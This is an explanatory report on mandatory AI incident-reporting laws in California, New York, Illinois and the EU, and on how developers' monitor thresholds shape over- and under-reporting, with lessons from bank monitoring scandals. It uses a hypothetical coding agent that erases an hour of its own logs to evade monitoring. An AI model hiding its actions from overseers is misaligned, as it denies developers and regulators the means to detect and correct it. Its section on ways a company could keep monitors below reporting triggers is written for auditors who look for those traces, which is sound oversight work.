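# Strategic over-reporting and under-reporting by AI developers facing mandatory alert duties

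## What must AI developers report, and what sets off the duty?

Several governments now require the companies that build the most powerful AI systems to tell a public authority about certain dangerous events, such as a model causing mass harm or deceiving the people who oversee it. Officials have almost no way to observe these events directly, so they rely on the companies' own monitors. A monitor is software, sometimes combined with human reviewers, that checks an AI system's use or behavior for signs of danger. The company that must report therefore also builds the monitor, decides how sensitive to make it, and sees the results first.

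This arrangement leaves room for two problems. Under-reporting means sending fewer reports of serious events than lawmakers intended. A company can do this without concealing any known incident, by tuning its monitors to detect little. Over-reporting means sending so many weak reports that officials have trouble finding the serious ones. Some of this behavior is strategic, and some is plain caution. Banks, which must report suspicious payments, and factories, which measure their own pollution, have worked under similar duties for decades. The duties on AI developers are so new that much of the measured evidence comes from these older industries, and it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

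### From a monitor's score to an official's desk

Suppose a developer uses its own model as a coding agent, and the agent edits a script so that an hour of its work leaves no log. A monitor, often a second AI model, reads the agent's actions and scores how suspicious they look, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer has already chosen what the monitor reads (customer traffic or internal use, all of it or a sample), which kinds of behavior to train it on, and the alarm threshold, which is the score above which it raises an alert. At a threshold of 0.90 the edit raises an alert, but at 0.95 it doesn't, and nobody at the company learns of it.

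An alert is only a warning inside the company. An analyst reads the surrounding records and decides whether the agent was hiding something or just reducing a script's excessive output. Managers also decide how many analysts to employ, how long each may spend on an alert, and who may close a case without a second opinion.

If the analyst passes the case on, lawyers compare the facts with the statute. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they would have to ask whether the agent used "deceptive techniques" to subvert monitoring, and whether it did so in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Competent lawyers could easily disagree, and such vagueness can last for years. Commenting on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that a 2022 federal law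 on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

Once the lawyers conclude that the event qualifies, the company writes its report. California's reporting mechanism covers four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company decides how much to add. The list does not include the monitor's score, the alarm threshold or the number of similar alerts that analysts closed. Without that information, an official reading about the missing log cannot tell whether it was an isolated event or the only one of fifty similar cases to be reported.

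Officials then have to triage the reports, choosing which to examine closely because they can properly review only a limited number in a given period. The choice is theirs, but the company has already shaped the task through the volume and quality of what it sent. California's officials must review every incident report from a developer and may review those from the public, but how they should sort them is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists triage among the design choices California faces in implementing the law. In Europe, the independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

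### False positives and false negatives

A monitor can raise an alert about something harmless (a false positive) or miss a dangerous event (a false negative). Lowering the alarm threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Because dangerous events are rare, catching each additional one brings more false positives than most people expect.

In a hypothetical example, a company's systems handle 10 million sessions a month, of which 100 are dangerous. With a low threshold, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions, or about 10,000 false positives. Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. The company then raises the threshold so that the monitor flags only one in every 100,000 harmless sessions. This reduces false positives to about 100 a month, which a small team can handle, but the monitor now catches only 50 of the dangerous sessions.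 One alert in three is real, and the number of missed dangerous sessions rises from 10 to 50. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once, so the company would need a better monitor to do that.

Companies also notice false positives more readily than false negatives, because analysts have to review them and that costs money every day. False negatives never appear in the alert queue, so the company learns of them only if harm follows, an outsider complains, or somebody deliberately examines cases below the threshold. A low alert count could therefore come from either a safe system or a high threshold.

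More serious events can go unreported at later steps, even if no one behaves badly. If the monitor catches 90% of serious events, analysts pass on 80% of those, and lawyers classify half of what they receive as reportable, the authority hears about 36% of the total.

### The duties and their start dates

Two duties are in force in December 2026. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. The European Union's AI Act has covered new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

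New York and Illinois have enacted laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Members of Congress have proposed two federal duties, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), but neither bill is law.

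| Law or bill | Status | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
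| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | 2 to 15 days from awareness, under the code | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
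| FRONTIER Act | House bill | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Department of Commerce | $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | 7 days from knowledge or a reasonable belief | Department of Commerce | $2 million per violation per day |

All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act add a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In those cases the developer must alert the police or, under the state laws, another suitable authority. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Secretary of Commerce set the shorter deadline.

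### California

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
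2. actual harm, when a catastrophic risk comes to pass;
3. a frontier model slipping out of control, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
4. a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke such behavior, where this shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

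Weight theft, catastrophic harm and loss of control become reportable only after damage has occurred. If a thief has copied a model's weights but not yet used them, the theft is not a critical safety incident in California. The same condition affects whether the 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable. Deception is the only category that can require a report before anyone is harmed. It is also the one a company is least likely to discover without a working monitor, because it involves a model evading oversight.

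SB 53 sets no alarm threshold or minimum detection rate for monitors. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They face a penalty if they break their own framework, so how much monitoring they are bound to do depends on how specific their promises are.

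The penalty for failing to report also applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must file the same reports. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and its $1 million maximum is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public will see only an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary, starting in January 2027. Outsiders will therefore struggle to check whether a particular company reported a particular event. They can, however, submit their own reports through the online portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which developers also use. Large developers must also send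 Cal OES regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, even if no incident has occurred.

### New York and Illinois

Both states adopted California's four categories almost word for word, and both also keep incident reports out of public records. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonized and as a de facto national standard.

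For strategic behavior, the most important difference between the state laws is the event that starts the reporting period. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, and a company could argue that it discovered nothing until its lawyers had finished classifying the event. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test or a formal determination by the company. A court could find that the analyst who first read the alert already had those facts, whatever the lawyers concluded two weeks later. The reasonable-belief test therefore limits slow review more than the shorter deadline does. But an alert that no employee has opened probably doesn't start the reporting period in any of the three states.

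New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, which gives officials a source of money for triage that SB 53 does not provide. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would examine compliance with it mainly through what the company's framework says about identifying incidents.

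### The European Union

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 101, the Commission can impose the fines shown in the table.

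The Act's wording leaves timing open, and the code of practice fills the gap. The code is voluntary, and a company may show compliance in other ways. Those who sign it agree to send a first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own;
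- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement or suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the event. The company then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

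The code differs from the state laws in several ways. Signatories must report the theft of model weights even if no one is injured. They must also look for incidents outside their own monitoring, in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, which makes it harder for a company to use the lack of a software alert as an excuse. The final report must include any patterns from monitoring that plausibly relate to the incident, such as data on near misses. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the company may combine them in one report, which spares officials some duplicates but makes the number of reports hard to interpret. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

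### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees. Obernolte's office says the bill is meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with a uniform national standard. The bill keeps California's four categories but drops the injury condition for weight theft and loss of control, so a developer would have to report stolen weights within 72 hours even if the thief had not used the copy.

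Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover much more. Developers would have to report behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators or resist shutdown. They would also have to report dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to speed up serious cyberattacks or weapons development, even if nobody had used them. The text from Moran's office, dated June 23, 2026, leaves the bill number and committee blank. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that Moran thought a separate reporting bill might win bipartisan support more easily than a broad package.

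Near misses also count, but only if luck or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented the harm. This condition gives developers more discretion, because a company that credits its own safeguards with stopping an event has no near miss to report. The bill would also bar governments from using a report to regulate or penalize the company that sent it, except to enforce the reporting duty.

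### Incident duties and alert duties

All of these texts impose an incident duty, which requires the company to report once it knows, or has good reason to believe, that a certain kind of event has happened. An alert duty would instead require the company to forward its monitor's alerts, or all those above a set score, before anyone there had decided what they meant.

Under a true alert duty, the score of 0.93 would be enough to require a report on the coding agent that erased an hour of its own log. In California, and in New York and Illinois from January, the company would report the episode only if its lawyers concluded that the agent had deceived the developer and that the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The episode matches none of the harms listed in the EU code, so officials there might learn of it only as a near miss in a report about something else. Under the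 FRONTIER Act, the company might also have to report it as loss of control, a term the bill does not define. Moran's bill would probably require a report within seven days of an analyst concluding that the agent was evading oversight. Of the six, that bill comes closest to an alert duty, but it still depends on a human judgment inside the company.

The laws in force, then, require companies to report incidents but mostly don't require them to report alerts. Under-reporting is already a concern under these laws. A flood of automated alerts is mainly a concern under a stricter duty, which legislators could adopt but so far have not. Under such a duty, the company would no longer handle review and legal classification. It would still choose what its monitor reads and, unless the law set one, the alarm threshold. It would make those choices knowing that every alert goes to the government.

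## Why would a developer set its alarm at a different level from the one the public needs?

Every report is a burden to the developer that sends it, but the developer loses from a missed case only if somebody finds out. A missed case harms the public whether or not anyone discovers it, and the public also loses when officials spend time on reports that lead nowhere. Because their losses differ, the developer and the public would choose different alarm thresholds for the same monitor. Whether the developer's threshold is too high or too low depends largely on how much it expects to lose if a missed case is discovered.

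### The reporting rule

Consider a company deciding whether to report a single session. Its decision depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the session is serious, given what the company knows;
- c, the cost of a report to the company, including analysts' and lawyers' time and the work of answering officials' questions;
- q, the chance that a victim, journalist, inspector or other outsider later discovers a serious case that the company did not report;
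- F, the company's loss if that happens, including fines, lawsuits and lost customers.

Reporting costs c. Staying silent costs F, but only if the session really is serious and somebody discovers it, so the expected cost of silence is p × q × F. The company saves money by reporting when pqF is greater than c. Dividing both sides by qF gives the rule:

**p > c/(qF)**

Suppose a report costs the company $20,000, outsiders discover 5% of serious cases that go unreported, and each discovery costs the company $1 million. Not reporting a serious case then costs $50,000 on average. The company will report a session only if it thinks the session has more than a 40% chance (20,000/50,000) of being serious.

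Takáts (2006) used the same comparison for banks in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, which models how excessive reporting makes reports less informative. In the model, a bank files a report only if the expected fine for not filing is at least the cost of filing. Takáts counts legal costs and damage to reputation as part of the fine, and cites an official estimate that one filing takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. An AI developer's first reports will probably cost far more, because lawyers have to interpret statutes that no court has yet applied.

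The rule is a special case of a standard result in machine learning. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the best cutoff from four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. The cutoff can be far from 50%. In one example, a bank rationally refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would be so expensive.

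In deciding whether to report, the company considers harm to the public only to the extent that it raises F, and it ignores whether any official will read the report. It can therefore report too little when qF is small and too much when qF is large.

The evidence on q comes from banks, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used Italian data to compare banks' filings before and after on-site inspections. Banks filed more reports after inspections, notably when the authority followed up with an intervention. The rule implies this increase if an inspection makes a bank think discovery is more likely. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, so the inspected banks may also have improved their monitoring. A lower cutoff alone should mostly add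 weak reports, since the strongest cases were already above the old cutoff.

### How many reports can officials use?

In this invented example, a company's systems handle 1,000,000 sessions a month, of which 100 are serious. Its monitor gives harmless sessions an average score of 0 and serious ones an average of 3. Unlike the earlier score from 0 to 1, this scale has no upper limit. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The company forwards every alert without reviewing it, as it might under an alert duty. The authority can read 1,000 reports a month, and if more arrive it picks 1,000 at random.

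Overlapping bell curves are a common way to model a detector's mistakes. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses eye pressure and glaucoma to illustrate this. In its example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either.

When serious cases are rare, even a high score leaves a lot of doubt. In the invented example, the odds that a session with score s is serious are:

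(1/9,999) × e^(3s − 4.5)

The fraction is the ratio of serious to harmless sessions. The exponential term is how many times more likely a serious session is than a harmless one to get that score. A session that scores 3, the average for serious sessions, has less than a 1% chance of being serious. At a score of 4, the chance is about 15%.

With the alarm threshold at 4, the authority receives about 48 reports a month. It reads them all and finds 16 serious cases, using less than 5% of its triage capacity. At 3.1 it receives about 1,010 reports, reads nearly all of them and finds 45 serious cases. At 2 it receives about 22,800 reports, of which 84 are serious, but each report has only about a 4% chance of being read. Officials therefore find fewer than four serious cases on average, less than a tenth as many as at 3.1.

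The best threshold is about 3.1 because the reports then just fill the authority's capacity. While officials have time to spare, an additional report can only help. Once they have none, each new report displaces another, so it helps only if it is more likely to be serious than the average report. Lowering the threshold always adds reports that are less likely to be serious than the existing ones.

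Triage capacity therefore determines which threshold is best for the public. If officials could read only 100 reports, the best threshold would be about 3.8, and they would find 22 serious cases. If they could read 10,000, the best threshold would be about 2.3, and they would find 75. They would find only about 3.4 times as many serious cases with 100 times the capacity, because each additional batch of reports contains fewer of them.

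In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) proved a more general version of this result for services such as hospitals, where an algorithm flags people for a limited number of places. If only flagged people request places, and the service picks among them at random, the best policy is to flag just enough people to fill the places.

The answer changes if many requests arrive without a flag. In one of the paper's examples, 100 people compete for 20 places. Flagged people request a place with probability 0.6 and the rest with probability 0.1. Flagging the top 20% fills the places exactly, but flagging the top 30% does slightly better because the extra requests crowd out some unflagged people, who on average need the service less. An authority that picked from a single pool of company reports and weak public tips might likewise want a threshold slightly below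 the one that fills its capacity. California's officials can avoid this by reading the two separately.

Banks' own fraud teams face the same limit when they check card payments. According to *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020), a threshold that is too low often produces more alerts than a bank can process, and the bank then drops alerts about real fraud. The dropped alerts can amount to well over 30% of capacity. Capacity also changes from hour to hour, so a fixed threshold will often be wrong even if the bank chose it well. An AI incident office's capacity could change in a similar way when staff leave or a major incident occupies them.

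Officials might respond to a flood of reports by skimming them all instead of reading a sample. If a proper reading takes two hours, the authority in the example has 2,000 hours a month, or about five minutes for each of 22,800 reports. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output, cites evidence that patent examiners search less and grant more patents after a promotion that cuts their time per application, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. Hurried officials might similarly close serious reports as harmless, so skimming would not necessarily find more cases than sampling.

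### What the company would choose

Suppose the company now sets the threshold. It still pays $20,000 per report, and outsiders still discover 5% of missed cases. The table shows the threshold it chooses for different values of F, with averages for the cases officials find.

| Loss if a missed case is discovered (F) | Reports if p is above | Alarm threshold | Reports a month | Serious cases officials find |
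|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.4 | 4.4 | 12 | 8 |
| $10 million | 0.04 | 3.5 | 250 | 30 |
| $33 million | 0.012 | 3.1 | 1,000 | 46 |
| $100 million | 0.004 | 2.7 | 3,200 | 19 |
| $1 billion | 0.0004 | 1.96 | 25,000 | 3 or 4 |

A company that worried only about California's maximum penalty for a first violation would be in the top row. It would send about 12 reports a month and miss 92 of the 100 serious sessions. A company that feared ruinous lawsuits might be in the bottom row. It would report 85 of the 100, but with so many false positives that officials would find only three or four of them. Both companies would be minimizing their own expected costs, and neither would have to hide anything or want the authority to fail.

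The company chooses the threshold that suits the public only if the loss is around $33 million, and that figure depends on how many reports the authority can read. The right loss would be about $5 million if officials could read 100 reports a month, and about $330 million if they could read 10,000. A loss that produced useful reports for a large office would therefore produce more than a small office could read.

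Liabilities far below a billion dollars can also cause a flood of reports, because the cutoff depends only on the ratio of c to qF. If the company automates its reports so that each costs $200 instead of $20,000, a $10 million loss gives the same cutoff of 0.0004, and the same 25,000 reports, as a $1 billion loss did before. As AI systems get better at drafting reports, over-reporting could become a problem at penalties that now seem modest.

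The chance of discovery will also depend on the kind of incident. Victims of a cyberattack may trace it to the model, but when a model deceives its developer inside the company, there may be no outside witnesses. If F is $1 million and q is below 2%, the expected cost of silence is less than the $20,000 cost of a report, so the company would save money by staying silent even if it was certain the incident had occurred. The chance of discovery could easily be that low for deception, although it is the one California category that can require a report before anyone is hurt.

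Both failures may also weaken a company's reasons to prevent incidents. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) formally models how AI vendors respond to regulation. In that model, a reporting duty encourages prevention in proportion to the share of reportable incidents that reach the regulator in usable form. In the invented example, that share is 8% when F is $1 million, 46% at $33 million and about 3% at $1 billion. The low share is less worrying at $1 billion, because the prospect of such a loss already gives the company a strong reason to prevent incidents. The model treats the share as fixed, but here it depends on the threshold the company chooses.

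### If a serious report costs more than a trivial one

So far every report has cost the company the same amount. In practice officials may close a weak report within minutes, while a serious one can lead to an investigation, bad publicity or pressure to withdraw a model. Call this additional cost d. Reporting now costs c plus p × d on average, and silence still costs pqF, so the rule becomes:

p > c/(qF − d)

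When F is $1 million, even a small d makes a large difference. If a serious report costs an additional $20,000, the cutoff rises from 0.4 to 0.67, and the company reports fewer than four serious sessions a month instead of eight. At $30,000 the cutoff reaches 1 and the company reports nothing. This matches Elkan's condition that, in any sensible table of costs, a wrong decision should cost more than a right one. If reporting a serious case costs at least as much as staying silent about it, the cheapest policy is never to report.

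The same change barely affects a company facing a loss of $1 billion. Even if a serious report costs the company an additional $10 million, its cutoff rises only from 0.0004 to 0.0005, and the authority still receives about 21,000 reports a month. Consequences for serious reports therefore worsen under-reporting but do little to reduce over-reporting.

They could also change which cases a company withholds. Suppose the company is certain about two incidents, one minor and one grave, and qF is $50,000 for both. Reporting the minor one would bring $5,000 in additional costs, and reporting the grave one $100,000. The company saves money by reporting the minor incident and staying silent about the grave one. A grave incident would usually be easier for outsiders to discover and would bring larger lawsuits, so qF should rise with severity too. But a fixed maximum penalty doesn't rise with severity,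 and where the penalty is the company's main fear, the worst incidents may be the least likely to reach officials.

### If officials sort instead of sampling

Random selection is a pessimistic assumption. If every report included the monitor's score, officials could read the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. They would find 46 serious cases whether the company sent 1,000 reports or 25,000, and over-reporting would do little harm beyond the cost of storing the reports. But sorting doesn't help with under-reporting. If the company sends only 12 reports, officials still find only eight serious cases, because they never receive the others.

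Even partial sorting helps a great deal. Suppose the threshold is 2 and officials spend half their time on the 500 highest-scoring reports and half on a random sample of the rest. They find about 39 serious cases, compared with fewer than four when they choose entirely at random. Chan and colleagues simulated these mixtures for the services they studied. Flagging everyone could be the best policy when providers sorted completely, but with partial sorting, the threshold the researchers had derived for random selection stayed close to the best one across a wide range of mixtures.

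An authority can sort this way only if it has scores it can trust. California does not ask for scores, and a short description may not let officials distinguish a report that would score 3.1 from one that would score 2. Scores from different developers would not be comparable, since each developer builds its own monitor and a 0.93 could mean different things at different companies. A company that wanted officials to overlook a report could also give all its reports similar scores. Officials could build their own sorting tool, but it could use only what the reports contain. Assuming that officials select reports at random is therefore too pessimistic if they receive reliable scores, but more realistic if they receive only short summaries.

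### If the monitor gets better

A better monitor can reduce both kinds of error at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. In the model that Swets and colleagues describe, better evidence makes the two curves overlap less.

Suppose the company improves its monitor so that serious sessions score 4 on average instead of 3. With the threshold again set to fill the authority's capacity, officials find 81 serious cases a month. With the old monitor, officials selecting cases at random could find no more than 46, whatever the threshold.

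The better monitor helps even if the company's incentives stay the same. When F is $1 million, the company now reports 42 serious sessions instead of eight, because more of them pass the 40% cutoff. That is almost as many as officials could find with the old monitor at its best threshold. A company facing a loss of $1 billion still reports too much, filing about 9,600 reports, and officials find 10 serious cases. In this example, a better monitor therefore makes up for much of the under-reporting but only a little of the over-reporting.

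Developers and officials need to measure the improvement at thresholds they could actually use. A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen serious case above a randomly chosen harmless one. The old monitor has an AUC of about 98%, yet it misses more than half the serious cases at the best threshold. AUC covers every threshold, including many that would send officials far more alerts than they can read. *Partial VOROS* (2025) proposes judging detectors only at thresholds where true and false alerts together stay within officials' capacity. For the invented company, that means a false positive rate of no more than about 0.1%.

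Hospital data suggest that the choice of measure matters. Chan and colleagues ran simulations based on records from eight New York hospitals, where software warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Measured by what staff achieved with their limited time, a model with an AUC of 0.806 could outperform one with 0.826 by up to 22.8%. An AI developer could likewise publish a higher accuracy score for a new monitor while officials found no additional serious cases.

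When F is $1 million, reports and missed cases together cost the company about $4.9 million a month with the old monitor and $4.0 million with the new one. The company would therefore gain from the upgrade if it cost less than about $860,000 a month.

That calculation assumes the company loses as much when its monitor misses a serious session as when the monitor flags one and the company ignores it. The law may treat the two cases differently, because a developer in California can argue that it discovered nothing if its monitor raised no alert. If that argument removed the whole loss from missed sessions, the cheapest monitor would be one that never raised an alert, and each improvement in detection would only add to the company's costs.

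## How can a company keep its monitors below a reporting trigger?

A company that wants to report less can raise the alarm threshold, cap the number of alerts, monitor only part of its activity, classify events so that the reporting duty doesn't apply, or stop testing for missed cases. These methods are subtler than running a monitor that never raises an alert, which would be hard to justify to an inspector. All five can have ordinary explanations, so finding one in use proves little. But each leaves a trace, usually in the company's own records.

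The best evidence on these methods comes from banks and air-pollution monitoring, and it applies to AI developers only by analogy. U.S. Bank, the country's fifth-largest bank, used some form of all five methods before its parent company agreed to pay $613 million in penalties in 2018.

### The five methods and their traces

A company can raise its monitor's alarm threshold by changing one setting. If the invented company with 1,000,000 sessions a month moves its threshold from 3.1 to 4.4, its reports fall from about 1,000 a month to 12, and the share of its alerts that are serious rises from about 5% to about 60%. The company could truthfully describe the change as a large cut in false positives, without mentioning that the monitor now catches eight serious sessions instead of 46. The change does leave a trace, because alerts drop suddenly on the day of the change with no matching drop in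 activity.

A company can cap the number of alerts instead of setting a minimum score. The software ranks the month's sessions and raises alerts on, say, the top 1,000, so whether a session raises an alert depends on the other sessions that month. Suppose the number of serious sessions jumps from 100 to 1,000. With a fixed threshold of 3.1, alerts would rise from about 1,010 to about 1,430, which would probably prompt questions. With a cap of 1,000, the number of alerts would stay the same, while the number of missed serious sessions would rise from 54 to about 595. An investigator can recognize a cap by an alert count that stays flat as the business grows and changes when the company hires or loses reviewers.

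A company can monitor only part of its activity, so that the rest never receives a score. TD Bank excluded most checks and all domestic automated clearinghouse transfers, the electronic payments that carry wages and bills, from its automated monitoring. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank had postponed and canceled anti-money-laundering projects to keep to a "flat cost paradigm", according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. To find a gap like this, an investigator has to compare a list of everything the company does with a list of what the monitor receives, because unmonitored activity produces no alerts to review.

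Once an alert exists, a company may avoid reporting it by classifying it as something harmless. An analyst might record the coding agent's missing log as a software fault, which no reporting law covers. If the reporting period starts only on discovery, a company can also avoid the decision by leaving the alert unopened. Both tactics leave evidence in timestamps, written reasons for closing cases, and queues of unread alerts. An auditor could look for a harmless category that grew after a reporting duty took effect, or for high-scoring alerts that went unopened longer than low-scoring ones.

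The last method is to stop looking for missed cases. In a below-threshold test, investigators review cases just under the alarm threshold, which can produce dated evidence that the monitor is missing serious ones. Managers who receive that evidence must either lower the threshold or have a reason not to. Ending the tests prevents new evidence of this kind, but the old results remain on file, and an investigator can compare the date the tests stopped with other events.

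### U.S. Bank's alert caps

Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2018) with U.S. Bancorp, the bank's parent. The company admitted the facts in the agreement, so they are stronger evidence than prosecutors' allegations alone.

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal funds. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. In 2004 U.S. Bank began using monitoring software called SearchSpace. One of its tools scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. From 2005 the bank added rules, called queries, that searched for particular warning signs, and it eventually had 22.

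The bank set the scoring tool to raise a fixed number of alerts a month, as the software vendor had recommended. It cut that number from a high of 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. Employees usually justified the cuts by saying that the queries were more likely than the tool to find suspicious activity and should get more of the investigators' time. But the bank also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts.

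A shortage of investigators explains both sets of caps. As early as 2005, employees recorded that the caps were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a risk. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period and only 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In June 2013 the software flagged more than 57,000 customers for wire transfers, some perhaps counted twice, but investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

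The bank knew roughly what it was missing, because it had run below-threshold tests since at least 2007. In December 2009 its anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 tested cases had led to suspicious activity reports. The memo gave this rate as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%. Because the sample was small, the true share of reportable cases just under the threshold could plausibly have been anywhere from 24% to 50%.

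The officer warned that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", that a regulator could easily argue for reviewing more alerts, and that an increase was "imminent and necessary". He asked for a meeting about hiring and got no answer. He sent a similar memo in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators. That July, other employees proposed tracking subpoenas and similar legal demands so that investigators could review the accounts concerned, which they expected to add 340 alerts a month. The officer replied that the proposal was not practical until there were people to handle the alerts.

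By November 2011 the test results were worse. Over the previous year, the four queries the bank tested had average reporting rates between 30% and 80%, with an overall average of 50%, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018).

If a company follows the reporting rule, p > c/(qF), the share of cases just under its threshold that are serious roughly equals its cutoff. In the invented example, the best cutoff for the public was about 1%. At U.S. Bank, 50% of the cases just under the threshold were reportable, so the bank was acting as if reviewing and reporting a case cost half of what it expected to lose by missing a reportable one. The comparison is loose because banks must report mere suspicion, which is much more common than a serious AI incident, and because U.S. Bank chose its caps by headcount, not by weighing these costs.

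Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators. In April 2012 the bank ended the tests instead. According to the minutes, it did so because most of the suspicious customers found in testing would eventually cross the threshold anyway. This claim rested on a small sample, and fewer than half of the customers in it had crossed the threshold. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the main reason: the tests kept finding reportable cases that the bank lacked the staff to handle. He knew that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, could ask to see the minutes.

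### How the caps survived a change of management

The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials, including the anti-money-laundering officer, not to fit monitoring to the size of the staff. A new officer took over in July 2012 and soon ordered an end to the cap on the scoring tool. In February 2013 employees replaced the cap with a fixed score threshold, but they chose one that would still produce about 500 alerts a month, and the tool went on raising between 380 and 610. Anyone who checked only whether the bank had replaced the cap would have seen an improvement.

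Later that year, the new managers drafted a presentation for the chief executive that described the alert caps as "manipulation of system output". The chief compliance officer, who had since been promoted but still oversaw the program, removed the references to caps. He had also assured the new managers that the OCC knew about the bank's practices and had at least tacitly approved them.

The bank's monitoring had gaps besides the caps. From May 2009 it let people without accounts send money through Western Union at its branches, and SearchSpace did not cover those transfers. In 2012 the branches handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions worth $582 million, about half of them for non-customers. Employees who noticed something suspicious could fill out a referral form, but the anti-money-laundering department did not investigate the forms about non-customers' transfers until June 2013.

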